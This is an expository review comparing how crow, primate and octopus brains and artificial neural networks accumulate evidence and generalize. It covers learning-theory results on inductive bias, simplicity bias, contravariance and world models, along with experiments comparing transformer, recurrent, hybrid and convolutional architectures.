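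*Neurons in the crow NCL accumulate evidence during rapid decision-making* (Schmidbauer, 2026) reports three results that the model predicts. The neurons fired more when the motion was stronger. Their activity reached a consistent level when the crow began its response. This activity also predicted the crow's choice in error trials and when all the dots moved at random. The random trials are especially useful because the display favoured neither answer, so the difference in activity between choices must reflect something about the crow's decision.

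A neuron that jumped suddenly from low to high activity, but at a different moment in each trial, would also show a gradual rise when averaged over many trials. Researchers can rule this out only by looking at single trials, ideally while recording many neurons at once.

They could also test the model by changing the evidence during a trial. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* describes an experiment in which two monkeys sometimes saw an extra 100-millisecond pulse of weak motion. The pulses affected both their choices and their response times, as expected if the monkeys were adding up evidence. A similar experiment would show whether crows also add up evidence or decide from a brief snapshot, which is a serious possibility when decisions are this fast.

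### Are crows really twice as fast?

The comparison is less exact than the headline figure suggests because the researchers did not test crows and humans side by side. Live Science's *Crows may make lightning-fast decisions, sometimes twice as fast as humans* notes that the human times come from earlier studies. Decision times also depend heavily on the display. The two monkeys in the pulse experiment took less than half a second when the motion was strongest and more than a second when it was weak. Monkeys that wait longer on hard trials may also be more accurate on them, so a fair test would compare accuracy at the same strength of motion.

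Response time also includes the time signals take to travel from the eye and the time needed to move. The crows answered with a peck, while the monkeys in the pulse experiment answered with an eye movement. Bird brains are small, so signals travel shorter distances. Güntürkün and colleagues add that birds' body temperature of 40 to 42 °C speeds up nerve conduction. Some of the crows' advantage may therefore have nothing to do with how they add up evidence.

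Even if crows are no faster than monkeys, the similar pattern of neural activity shows that a region without layers can produce activity much like that of a layered cortex during the same kind of decision. The task does not require this similarity, because a brain could accumulate evidence in other ways. *Neural circuit models for evidence accumulation through choice-selective sequences (2026)* describes experiments in rodents in which neurons fired briefly, one after another, instead of steadily increasing their activity, and offers two models of how such a sequence could pass the accumulated evidence along.

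The similarity is not evidence that accumulation produces flexible intelligence. Rodents also accumulate evidence, as does a simple computer program that keeps one running total. An animal could judge moving dots very well and still fail to apply a rule to new objects.

The researchers' accounts also leave open where the computation came from. Schmidbauer calls its core principles conserved, which normally means inherited from a common ancestor, while Nieder told Live Science that evolution may have arrived at similar solutions independently. Recordings from crows and monkeys can't settle this, because the NCL and the prefrontal cortex could have evolved separately and still use a method of adding up evidence that the common ancestor of crows and monkeys already had.

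### Four features that may be hard to replace

Güntürkün and colleagues base one of their four hard-to-replace features, dynamic working memory, directly on recordings from neurons. In single trials, neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex fire in short bursts while the animal remembers something. The firing seems continuous when researchers average many trials. Fast gamma rhythms accompany the storage of new information, while slower beta rhythms help control the process and suppress gamma. Jonas Rose, one of Güntürkün's co-authors, and colleagues found similar bursts in the crow NCL.

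As a description of what crows and apes have in common, the list is well supported. As a claim about what flexible intelligence requires, it needs results that could refute it. Some possibilities are:

| Proposed feature | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Many associative neurons | An animal with few of them that passes a wide range of transfer tests |
| An area like the prefrontal cortex | A crow that still applies rules to new items while a drug silences its NCL |
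| Dense dopamine input | A flexible animal whose associative areas receive little dopamine |
| Dynamic working memory | A flexible animal whose neurons hold memories by firing steadily, even in single trials |

The first row is the hardest to apply because the proposal gives no minimum number of neurons. Honeybees have very few neurons but transferred the same/different rule. Defenders could reasonably reply that one rule doesn't amount to complex cognition, but they would then need to specify how many kinds of task an animal must pass and how many neurons that should require.

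The second and third features are also less independent than they look. Veit and Nieder found the borders of the crow's NCL by staining brain tissue for an enzyme used to make dopamine and marking the densely supplied area. If dense dopamine input helps define the prefrontal-like area, the two will occur together partly by definition. A better test would be to identify the area by its other connections, then block dopamine there and see whether the crow can still learn new rules.

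Recordings from pigeons could also narrow the list. Pigeons have an NCL with dense dopamine input, so if they showed the same bursts during memory tasks, the number of associative neurons would be the only item left that could explain why crows transfer rules more readily than pigeons.

### Where octopuses fit

Octopuses don't meet the criteria on the list as written, because they have no pallium. If they do have flexible intelligence, the list could at most describe what vertebrates need. That would narrow the proposal without contradicting it.

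A looser version might substitute the vertical lobe for the pallium. Most of the lobe's cells lie between visual input and the cells that influence attack, so they could count as associative. The lobe is a weaker match for the prefrontal cortex, because octopuses without a vertical lobe can still learn by touch.

Octopus neurons use dopamine, but the proposal also requires dopamine to carry feedback about successful actions to the areas that combine information. If serotonin turned out to carry this feedback in octopuses instead, the claim about dopamine would not hold outside vertebrates, but a broader claim that feedback is needed would still stand.

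Too few recordings exist to check the fourth feature. Much of the work on the vertical lobe has used tissue slices, which can show how synapses strengthen but not what neurons do while an octopus solves a problem. In 2023, Tamar Gutnick, Michael Kuba and colleagues implanted electrodes and a small data logger in three octopuses and recorded up to 12 hours of brain activity as the animals moved freely. They found several patterns, including large, slow waves, but couldn't link them to particular behaviours. Another group recorded from octopuses during sleep.

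None of these octopus recordings matches the experiments with crows, because the octopuses weren't following rules, sorting items into categories or weighing evidence. The left-right reversal task would be a practical starting point, because some octopuses have already completed many reversals on it. If researchers recorded from the vertical lobe during this task, they could see whether its activity changes gradually over many trials after a reversal or switches after one or two errors. A rapid switch would be the first sign in an octopus of something like the crow's rule neurons. To distinguish a rule from a habit of going left or right, they would then have to repeat the test with new shapes.

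## What theory says a system needs in order to generalize

Comparisons between crows, apes and octopuses cover only brains that evolved, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every possible learner of a certain kind, as long as its assumptions hold. The main proofs about generalization concern a learner's inductive bias and the information it has about its world. None of them requires a particular brain structure, though structure could still matter a lot.

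### Why every learner needs a bias

Suppose a young bird is learning which berries are safe to eat. Each berry is red or not, round or not, and shiny or not, which makes eight kinds. Any combination of safe and unsafe kinds is possible, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The bird tastes six kinds. The three red ones are safe and the three others make it sick. One red kind and one other kind remain, and four rules fit everything the bird has tasted:

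| Untasted red kind | Untasted other kind | Correct guesses if the bird trusts only the red kind | Correct guesses if it trusts only the other kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 2 | 0 |
| Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 1 | 1 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0 | 2 |

Every strategy for guessing which untasted kinds are safe averages one correct guess out of two, because each untasted kind is safe under half of the rules and unsafe under the other half. This applies both to trusting the red kind, which seems sensible, and to doing the opposite, which seems perverse.

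This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem from the 1990s. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen cases across all possible yes/no problems. A learner can beat 50% only if some rules are more common than others and its inductive bias favours the common ones.

The theorem gives every rule equal weight, and almost all rules are patternless lists of answers. Goldblum and colleagues measure pattern by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. Among all strings of a given length, at most about one in a thousand has a program that saves 11 bits or more. But they could greatly compress the correct answers in real image and table datasets, so those answers are far from random. If real problems share this structure, a general preference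 for simple rules could help with many of them, and each problem would not need its own specialized learner.

### Why many networks favour simple rules

Many artificial networks have a simplicity bias, a tendency toward simple behaviour, even before training. A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, such as the strengths of its connections. Many parameter settings can produce the same behaviour, and simple behaviours tend to have more such settings than complex ones.

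A single artificial neuron is enough to show this. Suppose it receives two items, each red (1) or white (0). It multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant, and fires if the total is above zero. If the two weights and the constant can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. With 12 of them the neuron never fires, and with 4 it always fires. The other 11 settings each produce a different rule, such as "fire if the left item is red". A randomly chosen setting therefore has a 16 in 27 chance of producing one of the two simplest rules, "never fire" or "always fire".

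The imbalance is much greater in large networks. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes evidence that the probability that random parameters produce a particular function falls roughly exponentially as the function becomes more complex. If several functions fit the training data, a network is likely to end up with a simple one, because many more parameter settings produce it. Real training adjusts parameters step by step instead of picking them at random, so this may be only part of the explanation.

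What counts as simple also depends on the network. The single neuron cannot compute three of the 16 possible rules for two items at any setting, including "fire if the items match" and "fire if they differ". People find both easy to state, and a network with one more layer can compute them. So two architectures could both favour simple rules but differ in how readily they learn the same/different rule.

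Goldblum and colleagues nevertheless found that very different networks share a preference for simplicity. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as flight delays into images and gave them to networks designed for vision, which generalized well even though the data had no spatial structure. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was exponentially more likely to produce simple number sequences than complex ones, and untrained versions with random parameters also had a bias toward simplicity.

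If many architectures share a bias, the choice among them matters less for generalization. Two learners biased toward the same rules will generalize in the same way from the same experience, however different they are inside. They may still differ in speed, memory and energy use.

Simplicity bias is a feature of common network designs, but not of all networks. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that changing a network's activation function, the formula that turns a unit's total input into its output, can change how strong the bias is. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* reports that making a network's behaviour more chaotic can also weaken it. Because the bias depends on a network's design, it remains an open question how far the brains of crows or octopuses share it.

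Simplicity bias does not always help, either. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes experiments by Teney and colleagues in which it improved performance on images, but *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reports an argument that it is poorly suited to tables of data. This is compatible with the flight-delay result, because a network can generalize well from a table and still do worse than one with a better bias. Simplicity bias also causes shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy cue that works in training and fails elsewhere. Pigeons may have relied on a similar shortcut when they used visual variety to sort large arrays of pictures and then failed with only two pictures.

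Varied experience may push a learner from shortcuts to general rules. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency* (Dittrich and Kinne, 2025) proposes that shortcuts carry an "exception tax" that grows as conditions change. Suppose a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe, plus 5 bits of exceptions for each new environment, while a rule that holds everywhere takes 40 bits. The two descriptions are equally long at six environments, and beyond that the general rule is shorter. A learner that favours short descriptions would then switch to the general rule without any change in its architecture. The proposal still needs testing, but it fits the finding that monkeys and pigeons memorized pairs when they trained on eight pictures and learned the same/different rule when they trained on many more.

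### The missing proof about simplicity

Goldblum and colleagues also use a bound on how badly a network can generalize. Suppose its function takes *K* bits to describe and it has trained on *N* examples. With probability at least 1 − *p*:

error on new cases ≤ error in training + √((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/*p*)) / 2*N*)

For a function of 1,000 bits and 50,000 examples, the last term is about 0.08 at 99% certainty, so the network's error rate should be at most about 8 percentage points higher on new cases than in training. But the bound holds only if the new cases come from the same source as the training cases, so it covers ordinary generalization but not robust generalization.

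The bound would still hold if we replaced *K* with any ranking of functions fixed in advance, even one that put complicated functions first, so it can't prove that simple functions are more likely to be right. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* identifies a related gap. Classical theory proves a link between generalization and the simplicity of a whole class of models, but the newer explanations rely on the simplicity of the individual model a network learns, and nobody has an equivalent proof for that.

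### Whether hard tasks leave only one kind of solution

In 2021, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed a different reason for capable systems to resemble one another, which is that harder tasks have fewer workable solutions. They call this the contravariance principle. In the berry example, a bird that has to be right about one kind of berry can use any of 128 rules. If it has to be right about six kinds, it can use any of 4, and if it has to be right about all eight, only 1 works. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) applies the same reasoning to systems that perform many tasks, since fewer representations work for all the tasks than for some of them.

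In the berry example we counted rules, but many mechanisms can carry out the same rule. Even the single neuron had 12 ways of never firing. A larger network could contain spare units, or two separate circuits for one job. To infer a system's mechanism from its behavior, we have to assume that it has few spare parts.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, make this assumption explicit and prove theorems from it. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear formula converts one network's activity there into the other's. Strong alignment means that individual units correspond, apart from differences in scale. If two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, then in the earlier one:

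share of units with a counterpart ≥ *m*/*d*

Here *d* is the number of units in the layer, and *m* is the smallest number the layer needs for the task. If a layer has 100 units and no network of that design can do the task with fewer than 60 useful ones, at least 60 must have counterparts in the other network.

The proof relies on the fact that a typical unit in these networks outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, which puts a kink in the graph of its response. A linear formula can't remove a kink, so the kinks that matter for the task have to line up. A second theorem shows that if two networks without redundant units match at the final layer, they must also match at the earlier layers, except for a set of parameter settings so small that a random choice would almost never land in it.

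Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable when the tasks are hard enough. The theorems give much weaker grounds for expecting convergence between a crow and an octopus, because they apply to networks with layers that can be matched up, performing the same task on the same inputs, whereas the two animals have different senses, bodies and problems. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that nobody knows how close brains come to having no redundant parts. They suggest that evolution favours brains with little redundancy because they use less energy. But *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) points out that biologists think having structurally different ways to do the same thing makes neural circuits more robust.

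In many experiments, several solutions remain. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical settings solved the same tasks in qualitatively different ways. The rhythm-switching study found several internal structures for one task, and it cites earlier work in which networks solved a single working-memory task using one of two codes, based on either firing rates or timing relative to a rhythm. A memory task therefore doesn't force a brain to use one code, so the similar bursts of activity in crows and monkeys need further explanation, such as shared ancestry or limits that apply to all neurons.

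A defender of Cao and Yamins could reply that these tasks were too easy. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2025 study by Ann Huang and colleagues that partly supports this reply. As tasks got harder, the networks' patterns of activity over time became more alike, but their connection strengths became less alike. So hard tasks may produce similar computations without similar wiring, which is roughly how the NCL and the prefrontal cortex compare.

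The variety of tasks seems to matter as well as their difficulty. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) describes networks that learned geometric tasks about the positions of 5,075 cities. Networks trained on different single tasks represented the cities differently, while those trained on several tasks represented them similarly, even when the networks had no task in common. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect this, as long as the tasks together cover the structure of the underlying data. But similar representations did not guarantee good generalization. When researchers later added new cities to networks trained on all seven tasks, using certain tasks to train the networks on those cities kept them from being represented consistently with the old ones and made generalization worse.

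### How choices reveal a world model

Some theorems start from an agent's success and work out what it must know, without assuming anything about its parts. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved one about agents that can achieve many different goals. A world model here means information sufficient to predict how likely each outcome of an action is. The theorem has four main assumptions:

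- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.
- The probabilities of what follows each action stay the same.
- The agent has at least two possible actions, and it always makes the same choice given the same goal and history.
- For every goal made up of at most *n* sub-goals, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

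Consider a world with two states, a box that is either shut or open. Pressing the latch of a shut box opens it with probability 0.7, but we don't know this number. The agent can shut the box and try again. We offer it two goals, to open the box at most *r* times in ten presses or to open it more than *r* times, and it has to commit to one before it starts:

| *r* | Chance of at most *r* openings | Chance of more than *r* openings | Better goal |
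|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

An ideal agent changes its choice when *r* reaches 7. We can infer from this that the latch opens about 7 times in 10, without looking inside the agent or touching the box. More presses would give a finer estimate, and similar offers about the other action and the open state would give us the rest of the model.

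If the agent is less than ideal, the switching point blurs. With δ = 0.4, it could also pick the 38% goal when *r* is 7, because 38 is just over 60% of 62. It might then switch at 8, and our estimate would be 0.8. The theorem limits this kind of error. If *P* is the true probability and *P̂* is the estimate from the agent's choices:

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For *P* = 0.7, the error is at most 0.07 for an agent with δ = 0.1 on goals of up to 101 sub-goals. For an agent with δ = 0.5 on goals of up to 10,001 sub-goals, it is at most 0.009. So an agent that often fails at very long goals must still have an accurate model, as long as its failure rate stays within the limit set by δ.

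Richens and colleagues also tested the method on an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the fourth assumption. Even so, the average error in the recovered model shrank at about the rate the theorem suggests as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

The conclusion doesn't hold for agents whose goals extend only to the next moment. If pressing the latch opens the box 70% of the time and shaking it works 20% of the time, an agent that wants the box open right away only needs to know that pressing is better. It would choose the same action if the figures were 90% and 5%. Many of the transfer tests that crows and parrots passed require a single choice between cards or hands, so by this theorem, passing them doesn't imply a world model.

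### Coping with a changed world

Robust generalization often means handling a changed environment instead of a new goal. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that this requires causal knowledge. The proof assumes that the best decision depends on the state of the environment, and that the decision doesn't alter the facts that determine its payoff. A doctor's diagnosis, for example, doesn't change which disease the patient has. The proof also assumes that the agent knows what has changed. The agent's regret, the shortfall in its average payoff compared with the best possible agent, must stay below a bound δ under a large set of changes. These include fixing any relevant variable at a chosen value, and random mixtures of such changes.

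Suppose an idealized crow can either dig in a lawn, where it gets a reward of 1 if worms are near the surface and 0 if they aren't, or visit a bin, where it always gets 0.4. We tell the crow that someone will water the lawn with probability *q*, and will otherwise keep it dry and remove the worms. The expected reward for digging is then *q* times the probability that watering brings up worms. If the crow switches from the bin to the lawn when *q* reaches 0.5, that probability must be 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

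We can also find out what the crow knows about dry lawns. This time someone always keeps the lawn dry, and adds worms with probability 1 − *q*. If worms come up on a dry lawn with probability *x*, the crow finds worms by digging with probability *qx* + (1 − *q*). If the crow switches from the lawn to the bin at *q* = 2/3, we can infer that *x* is 0.1. Worms come up with probability 0.8 on a watered lawn, so watering causes worms to come up.

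Richens and Everitt prove that this method works in almost all environments that meet their assumptions. It recovers both the pattern of causes and the probabilities, for everything that influences the payoff. If the agent's decisions are perfect, the model is exact. Otherwise:

|*P*′ − *P*| ≤ γ(δ)

*P* is any of the true conditional probabilities, *P*′ is its recovered value, and γ is a limit on the error that is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. With larger errors, weak causal links may be impossible to detect. The researchers also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximate causal model has enough information to do well under these changes.

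A predictive model requires less knowledge than a causal one. In an undisturbed garden, an agent could pursue many goals by knowing how wetness and worms tend to change together, without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know which causes which once someone interferes with the garden. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

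### Architecture, data and goals

The theorems apply to any architecture, which favours the view that many structures can support robust generalization. But they are this general because they require very little for an agent to count as having a model. An agent with a huge table listing the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem about goals, and we could extract a world model from its choices, even though it never plans or imagines anything. So the theorem gives no reason to expect a brain region that holds the model, or neurons that simulate the future.

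No animal could fill in such a table from experience. A real learner has to learn the model from limited data, and its architecture may affect how much data it needs. The theorems don't quantify this effect. Experiments that train different networks on the same data are a better way to study it.

Some data are insufficient whatever the architecture. An agent that has only watched lawns may know exactly how often they are wet and how often they have worms, but those frequencies could arise either because wetness brings up worms or because worms somehow make lawns wet. Richens and Everitt point out that no learner can tell these possibilities apart without further assumptions or experience of interventions. An animal that handles objects and sees what happens therefore has an advantage over one that only watches, whatever kind of brain it has.

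It is also unclear how far the theorems apply to real animals. Nobody has tested a crow or an octopus on anything like the range of goals or changes the theorems require. An animal that can keep trying may also succeed with little advance knowledge, as an octopus might when it moves a box around until the box comes through a hole. In 1991, Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour in general could arise from constant interaction with the world, without internal models. Richens and colleagues' result counts against this for agents that must succeed at long tasks without repeated attempts. However, they proved the result only for fully observable environments, which excludes most of what an animal faces. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to partially observable environments.

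Finally, a world model doesn't determine what an agent will use it for. Richens and Everitt prove that the same causal model can guide good decisions for any goal that depends on its variables. For example, a crow that knows watering a lawn brings up worms can use this to find food, while a gardener can use the same knowledge to keep crows away.

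## Experiments that vary the architecture of artificial networks

Experiments on artificial networks come much closer to isolating the effect of architecture than comparisons of crows with apes do. Researchers can train two designs on the same data with the same learning rule, then test both on the same new cases. In these experiments, architecture strongly affects how much data a network needs, and some designs can't do certain tasks at all. But designs that do equally well on familiar cases often do about equally well on unfamiliar ones.

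### Language models trained on the same text

Most language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a record of every token so far. A mechanism called attention lets it look back at any of them. Recurrent networks and state-space models such as Mamba keep only a fixed-size summary, which they update after each token.

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a transformer of about 7 billion parameters with a hybrid of similar size in which three-quarters of the layers were recurrent. The hybrid needed 35% fewer training tokens to reach the same loss, which is high when a model gives low probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. It needed 49% fewer to reach the same score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

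The two large training runs differed in a few settings, so the researchers also trained smaller models under matched conditions, with up to about 1 billion parameters. They summarized the results with a formula:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The exponents α and β, which determine how quickly extra parameters and data help, did not differ detectably between designs. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, *B* was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. Because the exponent is small, this difference means that the hybrid needs over 40% less data than the transformer to reach a given value of the last term. Similarly, Clark's nutcrackers needed half as many pictures as pigeons to learn the same/different rule fully.

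Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, asked a different question, which was how well two designs do on new tasks once they have reached the same loss on general text. They examined over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Most came from transformers, such as Llama, or from Mamba. These are some of their results for models of about 420 million parameters:

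| Training text | Design | Loss on general text | Loss on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted version) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted version) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |

Changing the design altered the loss on test tasks by at most 0.16, while changing the training text altered it by up to 0.87. The two Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 predicted general text equally well, but their losses on the test tasks differed by 0.74. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that common designs may have very similar inductive biases. Their models were small, though, and Mamba never beat chance on at least one of the tests, so part of this comparison concerns tasks the models couldn't yet do.

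They also argue that other designs are unlikely to behave differently, but an older experiment suggests otherwise. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained over 100 models of ten designs on the same text. A standard transformer and a Funnel Transformer, which shortens its input as it passes through the layers, both reached a loss of 1.61. After further training on language-understanding tasks, the standard transformer scored 78.3 on SuperGLUE, while the Funnel Transformer scored 68.0 despite having about four times as many parameters. A design based on convolution, which combines each token only with its neighbours, scored about ten points below a transformer with the same loss. Sufficiently different designs can therefore do equally well in training and still differ on new tasks.

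The best design also changed with model size. The Evolved Transformer, a variant of the standard transformer, scored slightly higher than the standard one on SuperGLUE at the two smallest sizes but lower at the larger ones. Moving from the base to the large size improved the standard transformer's predictions by 8.4%, but improved those of the Performer, a variant that approximates attention with less computation, by only 2.7%. Comparing designs at one size can therefore be misleading, which is also a reason for caution when comparing a raven with a chimpanzee, which has six times as many pallial neurons.

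### What a fixed-size memory can't do

The largest differences between designs appear on artificial tasks that require a particular kind of memory. Merrill and colleagues trained three networks to predict the results of short computer programs. In the recall task, each program listed a series of bits (ones and zeros) and then selected one, which the network had to predict. The transformer's accuracy stayed nearly perfect, while the recurrent network's fell to 83% with 64 bits and 68% with 128.

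A counting argument shows why a fixed-size memory must eventually fail at exact recall as its input grows. A memory of 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, but there are 2¹⁰¹ lists of 101 bits, so at least two lists must leave the memory in the same state. Those lists differ in at least one bit, and the network must answer wrongly about that bit for one of them. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) cites a proof that the memory any recurrent network needs for exact recall grows in proportion to the length of the input. A transformer avoids the problem because its record grows with the text. No animal can keep enlarging its brain as it takes in more information, so the limit applies to crows, apes and octopuses.

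The transformer did worse at state tracking, which means following a series of changes, such as the moves of three shuffled cups with a ball under one of them. Its accuracy dropped quickly as the number of changes grew, while the recurrent network stayed nearly perfect. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of steps in sequence, but a recurrent network takes another step with every token. The proof that this limits transformers relies on a standard conjecture in complexity theory.

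The recurrent network's success depended on a factor of 2 in the rule that updates its memory. If a network stores "the light is on" as +1 and "off" as −1, it must multiply the stored number by −1 each time someone flicks the switch. Without the factor of 2, the rule allows only multipliers between 0 and 1, which can shrink the stored number but can't change its sign. When Merrill and colleagues removed the factor, accuracy after 128 changes fell to 22%. By contrast, octopuses and cuttlefish strengthen synapses at different sites, but both arrangements allow the same computation. How much a structural difference matters therefore depends on whether it changes what the system can compute, which anatomists can't easily judge from appearance.

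The size of a network's memory doesn't fully determine how much it can recall. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) compared how many items five small networks could recall from sequences of the same length. The transformer recalled all ten, the maximum tested. Of the four networks with fixed-size memories, one recalled nine, another three, and two versions of Mamba with different memory sizes only one each.

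Architectures also differ in how easily they learn a task that they can do in principle. According to *Benchmarking the Computational and Representational Efficiency of State Space Models against Transformers* (2026), in an earlier experiment with models of 160 million parameters, Mamba needed 100 times as much data as transformers to learn to copy text. In a much larger model, using attention in only 7 to 8% of the layers was enough to close the gap on tasks that needed recall.

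The hybrid in Merrill and colleagues' experiments was the only network to master a task that combined recall with state tracking. But no design is best at everything. Ye, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* that a transformer with *L* + 1 layers can apply a series of functions one after another, while a hybrid with *L* − 1 full-attention layers can't, even if it also has 2^(3*L*²) recurrent layers. For *L* = 2, this means a hybrid with one full-attention layer and 4,096 recurrent layers can't do what a transformer with three full-attention layers can.

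A good test of robust generalization is whether a network can handle inputs longer than any in its training data. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) reports that recurrent networks, which reuse the same layers repeatedly, can track changes over longer sequences if the operations and their positions are represented suitably. Making an ordinary transformer larger did not give comparable gains, so architecture clearly affects generalization here. But even the recurrent networks fell to near chance on much longer sequences.

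### Photographs from a different source

Before these results on language models, researchers had tested the effect of architecture mainly on images. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested over 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers, on new pictures from the same source as their training pictures and then on pictures from a different source. Accuracy usually dropped on the second test, but a model's first score predicted its second very precisely.

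After rescaling, the models' accuracies on familiar and unfamiliar pictures closely followed a straight line. *R*², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.995 for 1,060 models tested on a newly collected version of a standard set of small photographs, and 0.984 for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. Architecture could still raise a model's accuracy on the unfamiliar pictures, but mostly by raising its accuracy on the familiar ones as well.

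Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of how this can happen. Suppose two kinds of picture differ by a signal buried in noise, and the new source weakens the signal by 30%. If the change is unrelated to the models' particular mistakes, a model that was 95% accurate drops to about 88%, and one that was 80% accurate drops to about 72%. The proof covers only simple linear models, and the pattern can break if someone who knows the models' weaknesses chooses the change.

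In some real cases, accuracy on familiar data is a poor predictor of accuracy after a shift. Models that scored 95% on tissue images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Adding random noise to the small photographs lowered the *R*² between the two accuracies to 0.44. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data, combined with irrelevant features, can make models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse after a shift. Many of the precise fits come from pictures collected to resemble the originals, so they are weaker evidence about cases that differ in kind.

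A related dispute concerns convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, and vision transformers, which can compare any two parts of it. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) reported that vision transformers needed two to four times less computation than ResNets, a type of convolutional network, to reach the same performance. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues argued that such comparisons used weak convolutional networks. They trained a stronger type on about 4 billion labelled images, and their best model scored 90.4% on the ImageNet test. Vision transformers in earlier papers had scored 90.2 to 90.45%, and Smith and colleagues estimate that these models used a similar or greater amount of computation.

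Smith and colleagues did not train the transformers, and they measured ordinary accuracy rather than accuracy after a shift. Still, a gap of a few tenths of a percentage point is strikingly small given how differently the two designs process images. A network trained on billions of examples may learn the useful biases that are built into another design.

### Same and different

The same/different task is the closest link between these experiments and the animal research. It once seemed to show a basic weakness in artificial networks. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018) reported that leading networks could not apply the same/different rule to new objects even after hundreds of thousands of training examples, and contrasted them with birds, primates and newborn ducklings. One suspected cause was that these networks pass signals only forward, whereas biological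 vision also uses feedback. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski et al., 2021) later argued that feedback might not be necessary for such tasks.

Two experiments from 2025 show how much the training method matters. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (Gupta, Rane and colleagues, 2025) used ten versions of the same-different task, each with a different type of shape, to test the kind of convolutional network that had failed in 2018. With ordinary training, the networks stayed close to 50% accuracy on most versions, even when tested on the types of shape they had trained on.

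The researchers then switched to meta-learning, using exactly the same pictures. Ordinary training looks for one set of parameters that does well on all the tasks. Meta-learning looks for starting parameters, θ, from which a small adjustment is enough for any one task:

φ = θ − α∇*L*(θ)

Here φ is the adjusted set of parameters, ∇*L* is the direction in which the error on that task rises fastest, and α is the size of the step. A network was trained on 4 to 10 labelled examples of one type of shape and then tested on three more. This procedure favours starting parameters that capture what the tasks have in common.

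After meta-learning, a network with six convolutional layers was almost perfect on all ten versions. When tested on one type of shape left out of its training, it was about 95% accurate for seven of the ten types and less accurate for the other three. But the method normally lets a network practise on a few labelled examples of each new type, so this may not strictly be a transfer test. Architecture also mattered, since a network with only two convolutional layers stayed at chance on most versions even with meta-learning.

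In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) studied a simpler network with a single intermediate layer. They varied its richness, or how much training changes the features that layer detects. These features adapt to the task in a rich network, but in a lazy one they stay nearly as random as at the start, and training mostly adjusts how the network combines them.

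A network of this kind can solve the task with just four intermediate units. Suppose each item is a single number, *x* or *y*. The units can compute:

|*x* + *y*| − ρ|*x* − *y*|

The network answers "same" if the result is positive. With ρ = 10, two items of 2 give 4 − 0 = 4, so the answer is "same". Items of 2 and 1 give 3 − 10 = −7, so the answer is "different". The rule works on new items because subtracting any number from itself gives zero. Items of 2 and 1.9 give 3.9 − 1 = 2.9, so the network wrongly answers "same". A larger ρ makes such mistakes rarer. The simple chain in the miniature octopus circuit could not solve the task because it had no intermediate step that compared the two items.

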